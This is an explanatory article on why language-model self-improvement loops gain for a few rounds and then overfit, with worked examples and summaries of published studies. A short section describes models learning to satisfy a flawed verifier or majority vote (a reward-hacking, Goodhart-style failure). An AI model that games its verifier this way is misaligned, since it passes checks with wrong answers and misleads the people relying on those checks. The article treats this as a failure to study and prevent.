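# Why iterative self-improvement of language models gains for a few rounds and then overfits, and how to stop in time

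## What a self-improvement loop is and what overfitting means in it

Iterative self-improvement is a family of methods that train a language model on its own outputs. The model answers a batch of questions, a check filters out the bad answers, and training on the rest produces a slightly different model, which answers the next batch. Researchers took this up mainly because expert-written training data is slow and expensive to collect. Scores usually rise for a few rounds, level off, and often fall if the loop continues. People tend to call that fall overfitting, but they use the word for at least four different failures.

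*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), defines self-improvement as a loop that runs without continuous human supervision and in which each pass builds on the output of earlier ones. The loop can include outside parts, such as test suites or a second model acting as judge, as long as nobody has to step in by hand.

### One round, counted by hand

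A round is one full pass of a loop that generates data or a proposed change, filters or scores it, and then makes an update. Suppose a model receives four maths questions and writes ten answers to each, sampled with some randomness so that they differ. When answering, the model is the solver, and whatever judges the answers is the verifier. The verifier in this example is an answer key. In other loops it is a set of unit tests (small programs that run a piece of code and check its output), a majority vote among the model's own answers, or the model itself acting as grader.

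| Question | Right answers out of 10, round 1 | Right answers out of 10, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 8 |
| C | 1 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 of 40 | 21 of 40 |

In the first round, 15 of the 40 answers match the key. The loop trains the model on those 15, each paired with its question, and discards the other 25. The retrained model then writes 40 new answers, and 21 are right.

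Pass@1, the share of problems solved by one sample, rose from 37.5% to 52.5%. Pass@10, the share solved by at least one of ten samples, stayed at 75%, or three of the four questions. The model became more reliable on questions it could already sometimes solve, but it didn't solve any new ones. It produced no accepted answer to question D, so the training data contained nothing about that question. Nine of the fifteen training examples came from question A, on which the model hardly needed practice.

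These figures also come from the questions the model trained on. To find out whether the model got better at maths, we need a held-out set, which is a set of tasks used only for measuring and never for training, feedback or selection. The peak round is the round that ends with the highest held-out accuracy. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a fifteen-round run that peaked at round 4.

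### What "train on them" means

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, determine how probable each next token is. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the tokens of a given answer more probable. It minimises a loss equal to minus the sum, over the answer's tokens, of log p(token | question, earlier tokens). Pretraining uses the same loss, but in fine-tuning, according to the handbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), trainers mask the question's tokens so that the model learns to produce answers and not questions, and they typically take steps ten to a hundred times smaller.

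The other route is reinforcement learning with a checkable reward. The model samples an answer, a deterministic checker scores it, and training raises the probability of the answers that scored well. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives unit tests, answer checkers and theorem provers as typical checkers. The simplest algorithm for this is REINFORCE, which *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) traces to a 1992 paper by Williams. For an answer y to question x with reward r, the common version with a baseline moves the weights in the direction

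(r − b) × gradient of log p(y | x),

where the baseline b is roughly the average reward. Answers that score above average become more probable and answers below average less so.

If b is zero, right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, the wrong answers drop out of the formula, leaving supervised fine-tuning on the right answers. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about its own method. This is why filtered fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can have much the same problems.

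GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is the variant that many recent loops use. It takes its baseline from the other answers to the same question. In the form that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives, each answer in a group gets an advantage

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

and training pushes the answer's probability up or down in proportion. For question C in round 1 the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation 0.3, so the single right answer gets +3 and each of the nine wrong ones about −0.33. For question B it is +1 and −1. For question D all ten rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the question again teaches nothing. So GRPO does learn from wrong answers, but only where there is a right one to set against them.

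The GRPO formula discourages large changes to the model in two ways. Clipping removes the incentive to push an answer's probability far beyond its old value in one update. The KL penalty lowers the training objective as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, often the model before reinforcement learning began. It measures this distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(p_new / p_reference) over answers sampled from the new model. The divergence is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical.

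### The main designs

A retraining loop changes a model's weights by training it on data it generated. Later work still uses ideas from the older designs, which are now mostly of historical interest.

Later self-improvement loops build on STaR, from 2022. Zelikman and colleagues started with GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and about ten worked examples. The model wrote step-by-step reasoning for each training question, and they kept the reasoning that ended in the correct answer. When the model failed a question, they gave it the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint before training. To avoid overfitting, they fine-tuned the original pretrained model in each round instead of the latest version.

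A year later, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind introduced ReST-EM in *Beyond Human Data*. They ran the same generate, filter and fine-tune cycle on larger PaLM 2 models, sampling 32 solutions for each competition maths problem and 64 for each coding problem. They left out STaR's hints because, in early tests, the hints led to many solutions with correct answers but faulty reasoning. They also capped the training data at ten correct solutions per problem, which limits the crowding that question A causes in the table above.

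SPIN uses reference answers instead of a verifier in the usual sense. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) took prompts with reference answers, had the previous version of the model answer them, and trained the new version to favour the reference answers over the previous version's. Over the rounds, a seven-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. In their theory, training converges only when the model's answers follow the same distribution as the reference answers, so they acknowledge that a fixed set of human answers limits how much the method can improve the model.

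*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also removes the list of questions. It starts with two copies of one base model and trains them in turn with GRPO. One copy, the questioner, writes new practice questions, and the other, the solver, answers each question ten times. The share of answers that match the most common one is p. The questioner's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, which is highest when p is ½, minus a penalty for near-duplicate questions within a batch. The questioner then writes 8,000 questions, the loop keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree, and the solver trains with the most common answer as the label. The loop uses no human-written questions or answers. *Absolute Zero* (2025) is similar, but it uses a single model in both roles and only coding tasks, where running the program checks the answer.

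An editing loop changes prompts, skill documents (written instructions that a model reads before a task) or code around the model, but not the model's weights. *SAGE* (2026) traces the development of these loops from systems that evolved populations of prompts to SkillOpt, which revises a skill document by small additions, deletions and replacements. The loop scores the current version of the system (the incumbent) and a proposed replacement (the candidate) on a selection set, the tasks whose scores decide which change or checkpoint to keep. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) showed a model the current instruction and four of its failures, had the model write four rewrites, and kept the best one if it beat the incumbent.

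Scoring candidates is worthwhile. *SkillOpt-Lite* (2026) describes a trial in which a coding agent read logs of earlier runs and patched the skill files once, without validation. The patched skills beat four full passes of SkillOpt on two benchmarks but did worse than the original skills on a third, a spreadsheet benchmark.

Papers in this area use "held-out" loosely. For example, *Admitted Is Not Effective* (2026) describes SkillOpt as accepting an edit only when "held-out validation improves". The validation tasks may not appear in the edits, but they determine which edits are kept, so they are a selection set and scores on them are not an independent measurement.

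*Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) describes a system that combines features of both types. The model's weights change, as in a retraining loop, but the model alters them directly by writing a program, with no gradient training. Whether a change is kept depends on the model's results on a hidden set of problems, as in an editing loop.

### What counts as a closed loop

All of these loops are closed or nearly closed, meaning that once they are running, new information from outside enters only through the verifier. An answer key provides one bit per answer, right or wrong. Running a program can provide more, because the output is also informative. A majority vote provides no outside information, because the loop computes it from the model's own answers. SPIN's reference answers come from outside, but they are fixed before the loop starts.

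Yang and colleagues draw a related distinction between data that a model generates only from its own parameters and data that it gets by searching existing sources or acting in an environment. AI-assisted research at a laboratory clearly uses the second kind. Models help to run experiments and analyse new measurements, people contribute ideas, and each pass can bring in facts that no earlier version of the model contained. A plateau in R-Zero is therefore weak evidence, at best, about whether such research will slow down.

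### Four failures under one name

Memorising the training tasks is overfitting in the textbook sense. Singh and colleagues found that accuracy on the training problems rose with every round, while accuracy on test problems barely changed after round 1 in maths and fell in round 2 in coding. They suspect the cause is the small number of training problems. The coding set had 2,342, about a third as many as the maths set. Their verifiers were answer keys and unit tests, which are about as reliable as verifiers get. Exact grading doesn't prevent this kind of overfitting, because a model can memorise a correct solution to a problem it will never see again.

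Exploiting a flawed verifier is different because the training signal itself is wrong. Go back to question C, with one right answer in ten, and suppose that six of the nine wrong answers give the same number. A majority vote labels that number correct, so training rewards those six answers and penalises the right one. The wrong number then becomes more common, and the next vote is more lopsided. *CoVerRL* calls this the consensus trap. In *R-Zero*, Huang and colleagues checked the majority labels against answers from GPT-4o, a stronger model, and found that the share of correct labels fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds as the questions got harder. Learned reward models have a similar weakness. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) notes that optimising any learned stand-in for quality risks Goodhart effects, in which the score stops tracking the quality it was meant to measure.

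A verifier that perfectly measures what matters rules this failure out by definition. But an answer key covers only the final answer, so bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number passes, and the loop then trains on that reasoning.

A loop can also cause narrowing, the loss of variety in self-generated data or answers as rounds go on. The loop trains on a filtered sample of what the model already produces, so frequent right answers become more frequent and rare ones may never be drawn again. Suppose that by round 5 the invented model gets questions A and B right ten times out of ten and question C never. Pass@1 has risen from 37.5% to 50%, but pass@10 has fallen from 75% to 50%, even though every answer the key accepted along the way was correct.

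Wang and colleagues describe the declining phase of their runs as the model continuing to fit samples it can already generate. Even a perfect verifier cannot prevent this by itself, because filtering only removes answers and cannot supply a correct one that the model failed to sample. But contraction is not inevitable. Singh and colleagues found that their largest fine-tuned model beat its base model on pass@k at every k they plotted, typically by the most at k = 1.

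The last failure, choosing versions by lucky scores, can happen without any training. A score on a finite set of tasks depends partly on chance, so keeping the best-scoring of several versions partly means keeping the luckiest. This affects editing loops at every step, and retraining loops whenever someone picks a checkpoint by its score. A verifier that grades every answer correctly does not help, because the chance lies in which tasks are in the set and which answers the model samples. In *Recursive Self-Editing*, five rounds of accepted edits raised accuracy by 2.50 points on the problems used to decide acceptance and by 1.45 points on problems not used in that decision.

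## How performance changes from round to round

Most of the gain from a self-improvement loop comes in the first few rounds. In studies that ran long enough to find a peak, accuracy usually peaked between rounds 2 and 9, and the later drop ranged from less than one point to 14 points. There are exceptions, including a loop that kept improving until about round 18.

### Saturation after two or three rounds

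*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported an early measurement of performance from round to round, using four Qwen-1.5 base models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters and GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems. Each model wrote many answers to each question, reasoned about each answer before marking it right or wrong, and then trained on the answers it had marked right. The training used no answer key.

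Besides accuracy, they tracked the generation-verification gap, their term for the accuracy of the answers the model approves minus the accuracy of all its answers. If 50% of all the answers are right and 56% of the approved ones are, the gap is 6 points. Training on the approved answers should raise accuracy by roughly that much. When the gap is zero, the model's filter works no better than keeping answers at random.

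The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as fast in the 72-billion-parameter model as in the 7-billion one, so using a bigger model didn't add useful rounds. The kind of check made more difference. When the 7-billion model skipped the reasoning and scored each answer by the probability it gave to the label "Correct", the gap nearly vanished after one round. Song and colleagues found the same saturation on MATH, a set of competition math problems.

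For the two smaller models, accuracy rose after round 1 by more than the gap could explain. Song and colleagues traced the excess to formatting. Before training, a lenient grader gave these models higher scores than a strict one that required answers in a set form. After round 1, the two graders' scores matched. In any study that grades by exact match, part of a first-round jump can therefore come from better formatting rather than better maths.

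They also measured pass@k for the 7-billion-parameter model. It rose from round to round for small k but fell for large k, a sign that the model's answers were becoming less varied. They suggest that the model fails to recognise rare correct answers and settles on wrong ones for some questions. Pass@1 alone would have shown a plateau but not the decline at large k.

### EvoCoT's third round

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EvoCoT*, tested directly whether a loop could keep improving. For each of several models already trained with GRPO, they collected the GSM8K and MATH training problems that the model still failed in all eight attempts. In each round, the model received a problem and its answer and wrote reasoning to connect the two, much as STaR does with hints. The loop kept the reasoning if the model could use it to reach the right answer.

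During the reinforcement learning that followed, the model first continued from the complete reasoning, then from the reasoning without its last step, and so on until it had only the question. The scores below are averages over six maths benchmarks.

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 63.6 | 64.3 | 66.7 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2 | 52.2 | 53.5 | 52.9 |
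| Llama3.1-8B | 19.5 | 20.2 | 20.4 | 19.3 |

All three models peaked at round 2, but the evidence for a real decline after that is uneven. Nearly all of R1-Qwen's third-round loss came from one benchmark, Minerva Math, where its score fell from 42.8 to 36.8. Its scores on GSM8K and MATH rose slightly in the same round. Its earlier gain is also uncertain, because more than half of it came from AMC 2023, a test of 40 problems on which a ten-point rise means solving four more problems.

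Llama's decline is more convincing. Its score fell from 80.5 to 73.3 on GSM8K, which has more than 1,300 test questions, and from 23.8 to 20.4 on MATH.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the loop stops producing gains when a model can't write valid reasoning even if it is given the answer. Sometimes the model rejected the answer, and sometimes it added the answer to the end of unrelated reasoning. They also checked by hand the problems that the model never solved. More than 30 of these, about a tenth, had a wrong answer in the key, so more rounds won't help with them.

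### Fifteen rounds on one model

Three rounds can show a plateau but not much of what follows it. Wang and colleagues ran their loops for fifteen rounds on MATH, starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model. At five points in the main run, they sampled eight solutions to each of the same 500 held-out problems. The path entropy in the table is higher when the eight solutions are spread more evenly over different lines of reasoning.

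| After round | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Path entropy | Distinct correct paths per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.58 | 73.8 | 1.887 | 2.704 |
| 3 | 42.30 | 74.6 | 1.906 | 2.736 |
| 4 | 42.99 | 75.4 | 1.846 | 2.643 |
| 8 | 38.28 | 68.6 | 1.537 | 2.087 |
| 15 | 28.93 | 55.6 | 1.173 | 1.412 |

The model gained only 1.4 points over the two rounds to its peak, so the exact peak round is not very meaningful. Wang and colleagues date the decline from round 9, but in their results the model had already lost 4.7 points by round 8. By round 15 it scored almost 13 points lower than it had after round 2.

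Pass@1 and pass@8 fell together here, unlike in Song and colleagues' results. At the peak the model could solve 377 of the 500 problems within eight tries, but by the end it could solve only 278. Both measures of variety in its outputs had started to fall by round 4, while accuracy was still rising.

The 47% drop in distinct correct paths from the peak somewhat overstates the narrowing, because a model that gets fewer solutions right has fewer chances to produce distinct correct paths. At the peak, about 3.4 of the eight solutions were correct, and they followed 2.6 distinct paths. At round 15, about 2.3 were correct, and they followed 1.4. The number of distinct paths per correct solution still fell from 0.77 to 0.61, or by about a fifth.

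The paper is inconsistent about which loop produced these numbers. In one passage, the run is R-Zero, which labels its questions by majority vote. Elsewhere, it is an in-house loop called Vanilla, which has no question selection or reward shaping and checks answers against the key. The paper lists the two loops' results separately, and the final score matches Vanilla's. If the numbers are Vanilla's, bad majority votes can't explain the fall.

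Wang and colleagues also ran five published methods for fifteen rounds from the same base model. One of them, R-Diverse, uses a questioner and a solver in a loop designed to keep the questions varied.

| Method | Best MATH score | Round of best score | Score after round 15 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house loop | 42.99 | 4 | 28.93 | 14.06 |
| STaR | 45.43 | 9 | 36.37 | 9.06 |
| SPIN | 47.55 | 7 | 37.41 | 10.14 |
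| Absolute Zero | 48.27 | 9 | 41.58 | 6.69 |
| R-Zero | 48.74 | 9 | 44.32 | 4.42 |
| R-Diverse | 49.91 | 8 | 45.47 | 4.44 |

Every method's score fell. The "best" scores slightly overstate performance because Wang and colleagues chose them after seeing the test results, but picking lucky scores wouldn't produce losses this large. R-Zero and R-Diverse, which both discourage repetitive questions, lost the least. This is consistent with narrowing as a cause, though the methods also differ in many other ways.

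These scores can be compared only with each other. R-Zero scores 79.37 on MATH in the paper's main comparison, while the best score here is 48.74. Stricter grading probably explains most of the difference, since the main fifteen-round run counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. Exact matching could also lower a model's score when its answers drift from the expected form, even if it hasn't become worse at maths. That would be the reverse of the first-round effect that Song and colleagues found.

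Formatting is unlikely to fully explain the pattern, because scores also rose and then fell on code. Wang and colleagues ran a Qwen3 model of the same size on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks graded by running each program against tests. Its score peaked at 59.10 in round 6 and ended at 51.70. Llama-3.1-8B on MATH peaked at 45.16 in round 5 and ended at 37.84. The pattern therefore appeared in two model families and two kinds of task, though all of these runs come from one research group with one set of training choices.

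### Revising one answer twelve times

Repeated revision can make a model's answers worse even without any training. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) had four models answer a task and then revise the answer eleven times. The models were GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, and each worked on 50 tasks each in coding, maths and scientific idea generation. From turn 2 on, a model saw only its previous answer and a short instruction. Some instructions were vague, such as "improve it", and others were specific, such as asking for faster code. Bad revisions weren't filtered out, so each became the starting point for the next one.

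In coding, the first answer was generally the best. Claude's first answers passed the unit tests on 90% of tasks in the runs where it was later asked for speed. The stronger models' pass rates then fell quickly, often to near zero by turn 4. Under vague instructions, Claude's code grew to more than 40 times its original length.

The setup probably caused part of this collapse. After turn 1, the model's input no longer included the task, so nothing in it showed which names and outputs the tests required, and a rewrite that changed one of them failed. The decline should be milder if the input includes the task at every turn.

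On olympiad-style maths problems, by contrast, accuracy rose over the twelve turns, from 32.4% to 45.2% for Claude and from 6.9% to 40.5% for Llama. Most of the gain came from the instruction to elaborate on each step. Llama reached about 82% with that instruction, but only around 20% when asked for a different method.

Those figures are surprising for an eight-billion-parameter model on problems this hard. A Gemini model graded the responses using the reference solutions, and at turn 12 it gave Llama's reasoning an average score of 3.72 out of 10. Many of the answers it marked correct must have had poor arguments behind them, and it may have scored long, detailed responses too generously.

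On the idea tasks, the models differed in how soon they began to repeat themselves. When Claude was told to be more novel, about 84% of the short phrases in its turn 12 answers hadn't appeared in its earlier answers. For Llama the figure was under 9% whatever the instruction, even though its answers had grown up to sixteen times longer. Llama's weights never changed, so a model's output can become less varied just from having its earlier output fed back to it.

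### Loops that kept improving

*Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (Costello, Guo et al., 2025) reports steady gains from a simple retraining loop. In each round, the model wrote ten solutions to every training problem, and those that didn't match the answer key were discarded. The current model then trained on 2,000 of the remaining solutions, at most one per problem. The next round replaced this data with new solutions, so any further gain couldn't come from a growing training set.

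On GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B's pass@1 rose from 41.9% to 52.5%, 56.0%, 56.9% and 57.6% over four rounds. Gemma-2-9B's rose from 66.4% to 81.1%, 82.3% and 82.4% over three. Both models improved every round, but the smaller one's gains shrank from 10.6 points to 3.5, 0.9 and 0.7. The test had 500 questions, so the smaller model's last gain amounts to three or four more correct answers.

Pass@20 for the smaller model rose from 76.0 to 83.0 in the first round and then stayed within 0.2 points of 83.0. After round 1, the loop made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but the model learned to solve almost no new ones. It also lost none, unlike the Qwen models in *Mind the Gap*.

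Some of the first-round gain may again come from better formatting, since the grader accepted only exact matches. When Costello and colleagues trained the same model on 2,000 of its own answers without removing the wrong ones, pass@1 still rose, to 45.1, but pass@20 dropped to 71.6. That data contained no information about which answers were right, so perhaps three points of the first-round gain did not depend on the answer key, and filtering produced the other seven or so and the better pass@20.

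This result conflicts less with the fifteen-round runs than it seems to, because training of the smaller Gemma model stopped at round 4. Wang and colleagues' in-house loop peaked at that round, and the five published methods all peaked later. If those runs had also stopped at round 4, they would have looked like successes too.

*On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) gives the model only topic names, such as "Abstract Algebra", with no answer key or list of questions. The model writes a question, an answer and a rationale. The training loop keeps the question if the model reaches the same answer both from scratch and from a paraphrase, but drops questions that the model already answers the same way every time.

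In the training step, one copy of the model sees only the question and learns to match the next-token probabilities of a second copy, which sees the answer and the rationale. The second copy's weights are a running average of the first copy's.

Without a reasoning phase, the small model Gemma 4 E2B improved from 37.5 to 47.7 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Its average over three benchmarks rose from 38.3 to 45.6, compared with 41.8 for a re-implementation of R-Zero. The larger E4B, with a reasoning phase, improved from 71.3 to 76.0 on average over four benchmarks. These figures compare each model before and after the whole self-improvement loop, so they don't show how many rounds the gains would last.

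The gains also depended on the topics, and a loop can improve on the scores its owner tracks while getting worse on related tests. With topics from three benchmarks, E2B lost 4.9 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems that none of the topics targeted. With topics from only two of the three, MMLU and GSM8K, it gained 7.6 points on the same test.

*From Memorization to Creativity* (Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte, 2026) ran a loop for 22 cycles in which a seven-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs that define small image-recognition networks. The loop trained each network for one pass over CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, and recorded its accuracy. If a network reached 40% and wasn't a near-copy of an earlier one, its program joined the coding model's training data for the next cycle.

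| Cycle | Programs that ran (%) | Mean accuracy of their networks (%) | Networks at 40% or more (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.0 | 28.06 | 2.04 |
| 5 | 32.0 | 29.88 | 6.82 |
| 10 | 53.8 | 37.70 | 38.04 |
| 15 | 66.8 | 47.40 | 80.70 |
| 18 | 59.1 | 50.99 | 96.81 |
| 22 | 41.8 | 49.48 | 92.86 |

Accuracy followed an unusual curve, barely changing in the first five cycles, making most of its gain between cycles 5 and 15, and levelling off around cycle 18. Khalid and colleagues repeated the procedure on two other image collections and got much the same curve. They interpret the plateau as diminishing returns and possibly overfitting to self-generated data.

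The share of all the model's programs that both ran and produced a network reaching 40% accuracy fell from about 57% at cycle 18 to about 39% at cycle 22. By that reasonable measure, the loop was already in decline when it ended. Mean accuracy doesn't reflect this decline because it covers only the programs that ran, and the share that ran was falling. The accuracy figures also aren't held-out scores in the usual sense, because the model faced the same design task in every cycle and the loop selected for success at that task.

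### What the longer-lasting loops had in common

A reliable outside check clearly helps, as the unfiltered Gemma run shows, but it doesn't seem to be enough to keep a loop improving. Costello and colleagues had an answer key, and Khalid and colleagues ran every program and measured the result, which may explain why their loops kept improving. However, Wang and colleagues' in-house loop apparently had a key as well and lost more than any other method, while Sick and colleagues made large gains without an outside check.

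Sick and colleagues' design tolerates errors better than ordinary fine-tuning does. In one test they switched off the filters and replaced three-quarters of the self-written answers with wrong ones. Their method's MMLU score fell from 42.7 to 40.8, still above the untrained model's 37.5, while the score from fine-tuning directly on the same answers fell from 38.8 to 33.1. In their design, the second copy only reads the wrong answers and can partly disregard them.

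Khalid and colleagues ran ablations on the architecture loop, removing one component at a time, and the results don't support the novelty filter as the explanation for the loop's performance. The filter roughly doubled the number of distinct designs, from 220 to 455, but mean accuracy over the whole run was 42.3% with it and 42.0% without it. Removing the 40% threshold had a larger effect, lowering the mean to 38.5%.

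I would put more weight on the data that the architecture loop started with.

Its 1,698 original examples came from existing networks and stayed in the training set throughout, so they still made up almost four-fifths of it at cycle 22. The loops that Wang and colleagues continued after performance peaked relied much more on the model's own output.

These results don't show a limit on AI-assisted research, which isn't a closed loop. METR, an independent evaluator, found in November 2026 that research progress at Anthropic was speeding up.

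The size of a round also varies widely between studies. Over 22 cycles, the architecture loop added 455 self-made examples, less than a quarter of what Costello and colleagues used in a single round. But Costello and colleagues kept their updates small, making one pass over the data at a tenth of the learning rate that Wang and colleagues list for their own training. A loop that changes the model less in each round should take more rounds to peak and more to decline afterwards. It would be useful to run Think, Prune, Train for fifteen rounds, with its answer key and fresh data unchanged, to see whether pass@20 stays at 83.

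## Why gains shrink and then turn into losses

A loop stops gaining when the answers it selects are no better than the ones the model already writes. Scores fall only if training damages the model, and researchers have worked out in detail two ways this can happen. First, each round copies the previous model imperfectly, so the new model can lose correct knowledge along with the errors. Second, a model can learn to satisfy a faulty verifier without giving right answers.

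### The closing gap between solver and verifier

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) modeled the plateau with equations in *Theoretical Modeling of LLM Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*. Their loop has a model write 16 answers to each question and grade them itself. They discard the answers with low grades, then train the model on the remaining answer with the highest per-token probability under the model.

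They measure progress by uncertainty, which is minus the log of the probability the model gives to an answer, averaged over the questions. Solver uncertainty, U_s, is the uncertainty of an ordinary sampled answer. Verifier uncertainty, U_v, is the uncertainty of the picked answer and is normally lower. The gap is G = U_s − U_v. *Mind the Gap* defined the gap as a difference in accuracy, which can't be measured without an answer key. The uncertainty gap needs no key, but low uncertainty doesn't show that the answers are right.

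The theory consists of two coupled equations:

dU_s/dt = −αE and dU_v/dt = −βE.

Here t is the number of rounds, α and β are constants, and E is a driving force that grows with the gap. When the gap is large, the picked answers differ a lot from the ordinary ones, so the model has more to learn from them. Sun and colleagues approximate E by the linear function kG − b. They assume α is larger than β, so the solver improves faster than the verifier and gradually catches up.

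Subtracting the verifier's equation from the solver's gives

dG/dt = −(α − β)(kG − b).

The gap therefore closes at a speed proportional to how far it still has to go, the way a hot drink cools to room temperature. If G₀ is the starting gap, the solution is

G(t) = b/k + (G₀ − b/k) e^(−k(α−β)t).

Putting this back into the solver's equation and integrating gives

U_s(t) = U_s(∞) + [α/(α − β)] (G₀ − b/k) e^(−k(α−β)t),

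where the limit is U_s(∞) = U_s(0) − [α/(α − β)] (G₀ − b/k).

Suppose the solver starts at 1.0 and the verifier at 0.6, with α = 1.4, β = 0.7, k = 1 and b = 0. The exponent is then −0.7t, and e^(−0.7) is about 0.497, so the gap roughly halves each round.

| Round | Solver uncertainty | Verifier uncertainty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
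| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

Both quantities end at 0.2. The solver makes half of its total improvement in the first round and almost 90% of it in the first three rounds.

The solver ends well below 0.6, where the verifier started, because the verifier improves too. With β = 0, the verifier would not improve and the solver would stop at 0.6. For the same reason, the solver's final value depends heavily on the starting gap. If the verifier started at 0.55, the solver would end at 0.1. If it started at 0.4, the formula would put the solver at −0.2, which is impossible because minus the log of a probability can't be negative. The constants must therefore change along the way in some cases.

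Sun and colleagues tested the theory on four small models over ten rounds. For Phi-4-mini, exponential curves accounted for more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty on both MATH and GSM8K, and the other models gave similar fits. In 15 of 16 statistical tests, knowing the previous gap as well as the current one didn't significantly improve predictions of how fast the gap would close, which supports the claim that only the current gap matters. The good fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because an exponential with free constants will match almost any smooth curve that levels off.

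For a one-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, the fitted α was 146 for a version with only basic fine-tuning and 16 for one that had already been through reinforcement learning. A loop that starts from a heavily trained model probably has less left to gain.

The bigger weakness is that the equations describe confidence, while people running a loop care about accuracy. The two usually moved together. For example, Phi-4-mini's accuracy on the MATH training problems rose from 30.3% to 45.1% as its uncertainty fell. But when Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-3-mini graded answers only as right or wrong, they lost accuracy on MATH in later rounds even though their uncertainty was still falling. Sun and colleagues suspect that the loop was picking wrong answers to which the model assigned high probability.

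On GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B's selected answers became less accurate than its ordinary ones after eight rounds. The selection rule tended to favour long answers, which may have contained more repetition. Training on these less accurate answers should make the model worse.

The equations don't explain why gains turn into losses. With a positive driving force, both uncertainties can only fall, so the theory predicts that a loop will level off and stay there.

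### Sharpening

The theory also doesn't explain why a more confident model should be more accurate. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains this with an idea it calls sharpening. The paper starts from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, which implies that a model can't gain information by training on its own output. But a model may hold knowledge that ordinary sampling rarely brings out.

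Finding the most probable complete response to a question is computationally hard in the worst case, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, so a model can sample many responses, score each one and keep the best. Sharpening means training the model to give its own highest-scoring responses directly, without the search.

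The reinforcement-learning version maximises the model's own score r minus β times the KL penalty. (This β sets the strength of the penalty and has nothing to do with the β in the solver-verifier equations.) The best possible solution gives each response a new probability proportional to

old probability × e^(r/β).

If the score is the log of the old probability, this simplifies to the old probability raised to the power 1 + 1/β. For example, suppose a question has only three possible responses, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With β = 1, the formula squares the probabilities and rescales them to 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%. With β = ¼, it raises them to the fifth power, and the most likely response has a probability of 91.9% after rescaling.

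Accuracy on this question rises from 50% towards 100% if the most probable answer is right, and falls towards zero if one of the others is right. Sharpening helps overall only if right responses tend to be more probable than wrong ones, and Huang, Block and colleagues found that they often are. On MATH, correct responses from Phi-3.5-mini had noticeably higher probabilities than incorrect ones. Across seven models and six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 samples often beat greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step.

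Sharpening also explains why the gap closes. Once the most likely answer has almost all of the probability, all 16 samples will probably be that answer, so the picked answer is the same as an ordinary one. By then the model has learned all it can from its own selection, including any mistakes in that selection.

In *Mind the Gap*, Song and colleagues reason that each round raises accuracy by at least the gap minus the update error, which is how far the new model's accuracy falls short of that of the answers it trained on. With a gap of six points and an error of one, the model gains at least five points. If the gap shrinks to zero and the error stays at one, accuracy can fall by up to one point in every further round.

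### Denoising and forgetting

Imperfect copying is easiest to study in self-distillation, where a new model (the student) trains on the predictions of an older model of the same design (the teacher). Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett showed in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (2020) that each round of self-distillation restricts the student to fewer basic patterns, so a few rounds can reduce overfitting but further rounds make the model too simple.

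*Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) derives exact formulas for how performance rises and then falls over rounds of self-training in linear regression. Each example has p numerical features, and its label is a weighted sum of them plus random noise. The procedure fits the first model to n labelled examples. Because n is smaller than p, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and the procedure picks the one with the smallest norm. In each later round, it draws n new inputs, labels them with the previous model's predictions, and fits a new model to all of them, with no verifier to filter the labels.

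The new model differs from the old one because n examples determine the old weights in only n of the p directions. The fit with the smallest weights sets them to zero in the other directions, so each round erases the part of the old weights that the new inputs don't cover. If there were at least as many examples as features, every round would copy the old model exactly.

Erasing weights helps if those weights came from noise. The noise in the first fit is spread almost evenly across all directions, so each round removes a fixed share of the error it causes. In the simplest case Wu and colleagues study, the signal lies along one direction, and the inputs vary much more in that direction than in the others. Almost any sample of inputs covers that direction well, so the signal fades much more slowly than the noise.

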